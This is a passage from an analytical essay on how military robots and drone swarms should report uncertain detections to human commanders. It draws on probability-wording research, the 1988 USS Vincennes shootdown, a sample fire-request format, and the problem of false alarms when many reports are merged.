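Intelligence services have struggled with this for decades. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about a 65% chance, but members of the board responsible for such estimates gave him figures from 20% to 80%, according to Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*. Kent also asked about two dozen NATO officers to turn such phrases into numbers. *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) recounts that the officers, who were used to reading intelligence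 reports, agreed on some phrases but differed widely on others.

The usual remedy is an official scale that gives each word a range. NATO's 2016 scale has five steps:

| Word | Chance |
|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60–90% |
| Even chance | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

On this scale, the scout would have to describe a one-in-three chance of a tripwire as "unlikely". That would be correct but dangerous, because the patrol should halt for any chance above 10%, which includes everything NATO calls "unlikely".

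But such words also imply advice. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, describe them as having a positive or negative direction that can shape what the listener does. "Unlikely tripwire" suggests walking on, while "there is a chance of a tripwire" suggests stopping, even if the sender means 32% by both.

"Likely" can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the robot's software gives a 32% chance that an object is a tripwire, 28% that it's a vine, 22% that it's fence wire and 18% that it's a shadow. A programmer could easily have the robot report its best guess as "likely tripwire", even though the object is something else about two times in three. A leader who hears "likely tripwire" and keeps finding harmless objects will soon stop halting for the warning.

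Numbers convey probability better than words, at least in written forecasts. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes an experiment in which 1,202 people saw the NATO scale and then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half would survive or die. Others read the percentage range, either alone or beside the word. The participants then estimated what probability the analyst had in mind. On all three of the researchers' measures, people who saw numbers came closer to the official meaning than people who saw only words.

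Adding the word to the number brought no further benefit. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes an earlier experiment with 924 people that compared four ways of presenting the US intelligence scale. According to Mandel and Irwin, participants agreed with the scale better when the range stood next to the word. Given the first result, that improvement probably came from the number.

Words may still be the better way to give advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words conveyed implied recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probability, while numbers conveyed probability more clearly than recommendations. A robot can state both explicitly, giving the chance as "one in three" and the advice as "halt", so that the leader can accept the estimate but reject the advice. None of these experiments tested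 odds spoken by a machine to someone on the move, so an army would need to check that soldiers hear "one in three" correctly.

### When a number is false precision

A figure such as 0.3214 is often only a neural network's raw score, though the four decimal places suggest that somebody has measured the robot's reliability that precisely. Objects that score 0.32 may turn out to be tripwires far more or far less than 32% of the time. Testers have to compare scores with actual results before a robot can report a score as a probability.

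Even a tested figure depends on where the robot is. The 32% assumes that 5% of stretches have a tripwire. If the real share is 2%, the same alert means a 16% chance of a tripwire, and if it is 10%, a 50% chance. The robot cannot measure the real share, and the leader may have only a rough idea of it from local reports, so the robot should say nothing more exact than "about one in three."

The number of tests also limits how precise the report can be. If three of ten test alerts were real wires, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide to justify even "one in three". If 32 of 100 were real, it runs from 23% to 42%. If nobody has tested the detector in the current conditions, such as heavy rain, the robot should report "not tested in rain" and give no number.

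Reporting the whole range would be more honest, and Chen and colleagues recommended ranges for military displays. But *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports that people calculated more accurately with single figures than with words, and no more accurately with ranges such as ".70 to .80" than with words. Ranges did help people understand what the sender meant in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, so a range is more useful for reading a forecast than for calculating with it.

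The robot can use the leader's threshold to decide whether to report a single figure. If the threshold is 10%, an interval of 23% to 42% lies entirely above it, so the robot can round the interval to one figure without affecting the decision. An interval of 7% to 65% crosses the threshold, so the robot should tell the leader that the evidence does not settle the matter. "Tripwire, can't rule out" would be a better message than a number from the middle of that interval.

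### Which aircraft, and which way it was going

Short reports have another weakness, which was evident on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter. The missile strike came seven minutes and eight seconds after radar detected it.

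The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly measured the Airbus's height and speed and received its civilian identification code, but could not identify types of aircraft. People made the errors as they interpreted this information and passed it on by voice. The inquiry concluded that Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. This account differs from that of Kahn and colleagues, who describe a crew rejecting its combat system's correct identification.

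The first mistake was attributing a signal to the wrong aircraft. An operator selected the Airbus on his screen and queried its identification code. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment received replies stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds because he didn't move it. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered. The operator announced a possible F-14 to "all stations", and many of the crew heard him. He gave the code but not where the reply had come from, so none of them could spot the error.

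In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, he also heard an incorrect report that the Airbus was descending, as an attacker might. It had been climbing continuously since take-off.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, a crew member may have called out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or may have confused the two on his display. The figures make this more plausible, because at the start of the final minute the Airbus was 12 nautical miles away at an altitude of 12,370 feet. Without a unit, "twelve, eleven, ten" could have meant that the aircraft was coming closer or that it was losing thousands of feet.

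*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) examines another explanation, given by Rogers, using the inquiry's data and interviews with him. The *Vincennes* had labelled the Airbus 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had reported it as 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131, without alerting anyone. Another ship then assigned 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. When Rogers asked "What is 4474 doing?", someone typed in the old number and told him that the aircraft was fast and descending, which was true of the A-6.

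*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the US Navy's own historical account, treats this version as fact. The evidence for it is good but incomplete. The inquiry's timeline shows one console displaying track 4474 for five seconds, a minute or two before the order to fire, with the aircraft at 11,900 feet and 110 miles away. But a five-second look does not easily explain why several people were still reporting a descent a minute or so later. The inquiry found that no mix-up between tracks had occurred, but that finding covers only the number 4131, and Rogers's account depends on the reuse of 4474.

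In both explanations, listeners heard a number without a reliable label. In the inquiry's version they did not know what it measured, and in Rogers's they did not know which aircraft it belonged to.

An officer on the *Vincennes* saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The officer was right, but he said only "possible" and gave no reason, and most of the room had accepted a different identification. If he had added the word "climbing", Rogers would have had something to check.

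The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat because it was climbing, slow and not using a radar. He did not pass this on because, according to an account the U.S. Naval Institute published, he assumed that the more advanced cruiser's captain knew something he did not. That assumption was wrong, and by the value-of-information rule, Carlson's assessment was the message most worth sending that morning.

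Better wording might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive by itself. The aircraft was flying towards the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and the ship was in a gun battle. Crowe nonetheless recommended that the main display show the word "ascending" or "descending", and that a senior officer confirm any report that changes the assessment of the situation just before the captain fires.

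At the time, the main display showed no altitude, and the operators' own consoles showed only the current figure. According to *Machine Failing*, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, argued during development for an indicator of how fast the altitude was changing. Without one, operators in combat had to compare successive readings in their heads, on paper or on a calculator.

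A robot can avoid most of this easily. It should attach a unit or a label to every number, as in "range twelve, height twelve thousand, climbing", and calculate the direction of movement from its own measurements so nobody has to infer it. It should identify an object by something the leader can see, such as "truck at the bridge", because the leader can't match a track number to an object without a screen. If its software renumbers an object the leader has already asked about, it should announce the change.

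The scout's eight-word message fails one of these tests because "ahead" could mean ahead of the robot, which is in the trees, or ahead of the patrol. If the two are facing different ways, the robot should use an extra word and report "tripwire, checkpoint three".

### A robot that asks to fire, or has fired

In all the exercises described at the start, a person decided whether to shoot. The robot's request may be most of the information that person has. The table shows a request from a fictional armed ground robot, followed by its report after the person approves the shot.

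| Item | Asking to fire | After firing |
|---|---|---|
| Who and when | "Gun Two, now." | "Gun Two, fired 14:20:31." |
| Action and authority | "Requests one burst." | "One burst, on your order of 14:20:24." |
| Which target | "Pickup stopped at bridge, 400 metres north of you." | "Aimed at pickup at bridge." |
| What it saw | "Long tube on truck bed, pointing south." | "Pickup burning." |
| What it inferred, and how sure it is | "Rocket launcher, two in three." | "Launcher still not confirmed." |
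| People at risk | "Two people beside it, not identified." | "Two people beside it before firing. Not seen since." |
| Faults and limits | "Friendly positions 20 minutes old." | "Friendly positions were 20 minutes old." |
| Need and default | "Answer within one minute. No answer, no shot." | "Gun safe. Send someone to check for wounded." |

The default, meaning what the robot will do if it gets no answer, matters most. A scout might reasonably wait or carry on, depending on its orders. But a robot under orders to ask before shooting must treat silence as a refusal, because otherwise an enemy jamming its radio would have the same effect as permission to fire.

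The line on friendly positions is based on the lesson of the missing codes in the Tornado shootdown. A robot should report any check it could not make or that is out of date, even if its other checks all point to an enemy.

"Two in three" also has to be judged differently here. A one-in-three chance of a tripwire was ample reason to halt, because a needless halt does little harm. A two-in-three chance of a rocket launcher leaves one chance in three that the tube is a drainpipe and the two people are builders. No fixed level of confidence suits both decisions, and no percentage can settle whether an attack is lawful. The robot should therefore report the tube, the people and the probability separately instead of announcing a "hostile vehicle".

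After a shot, the same separation keeps a wrong identification from being recorded as fact. A robot that reported "launcher destroyed" would also be claiming that there had been a launcher. The crew of the *Vincennes* made this mistake at once when they radioed that they had shot down an F-14. More than nine hours after the strike, the ship's written report still described an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found that the Airbus had been above 12,000 feet and climbing at about 385 knots when the missiles left the ship. It descended through 7,800 feet only after they hit.

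The error also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe first described the aircraft as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The correct figures were on the ship's tapes all along. A robot's report after firing should take its times, positions and measurements straight from the log, and leave the target's identity open until someone has checked it.

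### When many robots report at once

A false alarm rate that is tolerable with one robot becomes a nuisance with ten. The scout raises an alert on 14% of stretches, and about two-thirds of those alerts are false. If ten such robots each search a stretch, the leader gets an average of 1.4 alerts, and at least one alert 78% of the time, so a patrol that stopped for every alert would make little progress.

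Simulated drones have the same problem. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to five drones that searched for fires, vehicle collisions and oil spills. The operator typed one sentence, software planned the routes, and a small model on each drone scored the camera pictures and reported any that passed a set threshold. The groups found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. But a typical mission sent back 37 pictures, many of which showed nothing of interest. The median share showing the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills.

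The researchers suggest grouping neighbouring pictures into one report, ranking the reports, and letting the operator adjust the threshold at which a drone sends a report. They did not test these ideas with people, but the case for grouping is strong. Each picture covered about 170 metres of ground, and the drones took one every 16 metres, so a drone flying straight over a burning house would take about ten pictures of the same fire.

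Merging reports from different robots is harder, because the software has to judge whether the reports are independent. Suppose two robots search the same stretch of track and both raise a tripwire alert. If they make their mistakes independently, the second alert raises the chance of a real wire from 32% to 81%. If they run the same software and would both mistake the same vine for a wire, the chance stays at 32%. According to Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, agreement between two mistaken Patriot batteries was also given too much weight. A merged report should therefore state what the agreement is based on, as in "two robots, same detector".

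A second robot's report is also useful when it disagrees with the first. If the second robot searches independently and finds nothing, the chance falls back to 5%, and the patrol can walk on. If the system passed on every alert but dropped the "nothing found" reports, the leader's estimate would stay at 32% and the patrol would halt.

Merging can also cause the kind of confusion that surrounded track 4474, which began when software correctly combined two ships' reports of one aircraft. If a leader has been asking about "Scout One's wire", the merged report should keep that name even if Scout Four has a better picture of the wire.

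On a patrol, it would be better to rank reports by how much the leader stands to lose by not acting than by the detector's score, and to move a report up the list as the time to act runs out. Sautenkov and colleagues propose ranking by score, which would suit a search for a single fire but on a patrol could put the most important report low on the list. For example, a parked lorry two kilometres away, detected with 95% confidence, would rank above a possible tripwire that has a one-in-three chance of being real and that the soldiers will reach in a minute.

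If the leader can adjust the alert level, the display should show the trade-off between false alarms and missed tripwires. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms from 10% of clear stretches to 3%, but detects only 70% of tripwires instead of 90%. Alerts fall from 14% of stretches to about 6%. On the earlier figures, the expected loss per stretch rises from 1.9 to 2.1, so a leader with one robot should keep the sensitive setting. But those figures leave out the attention each alert takes from the other robots. If that adds a loss of more than about 3 per alert, on the scale where a halt is a loss of 10, the stricter setting is better, but the leader has to know that it also triples the number of missed wires.

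No setting helps robots find something on ground they haven't looked at. In five of the 11 missions that Sautenkov and colleagues' drones failed, the software had planned no stop near the incident, so no drone flew over it. "Nothing found" would have been true in each of those missions, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that there was no fire. A report from a group of robots therefore needs to list any areas they didn't search, as in "No fire found. East bank not searched."
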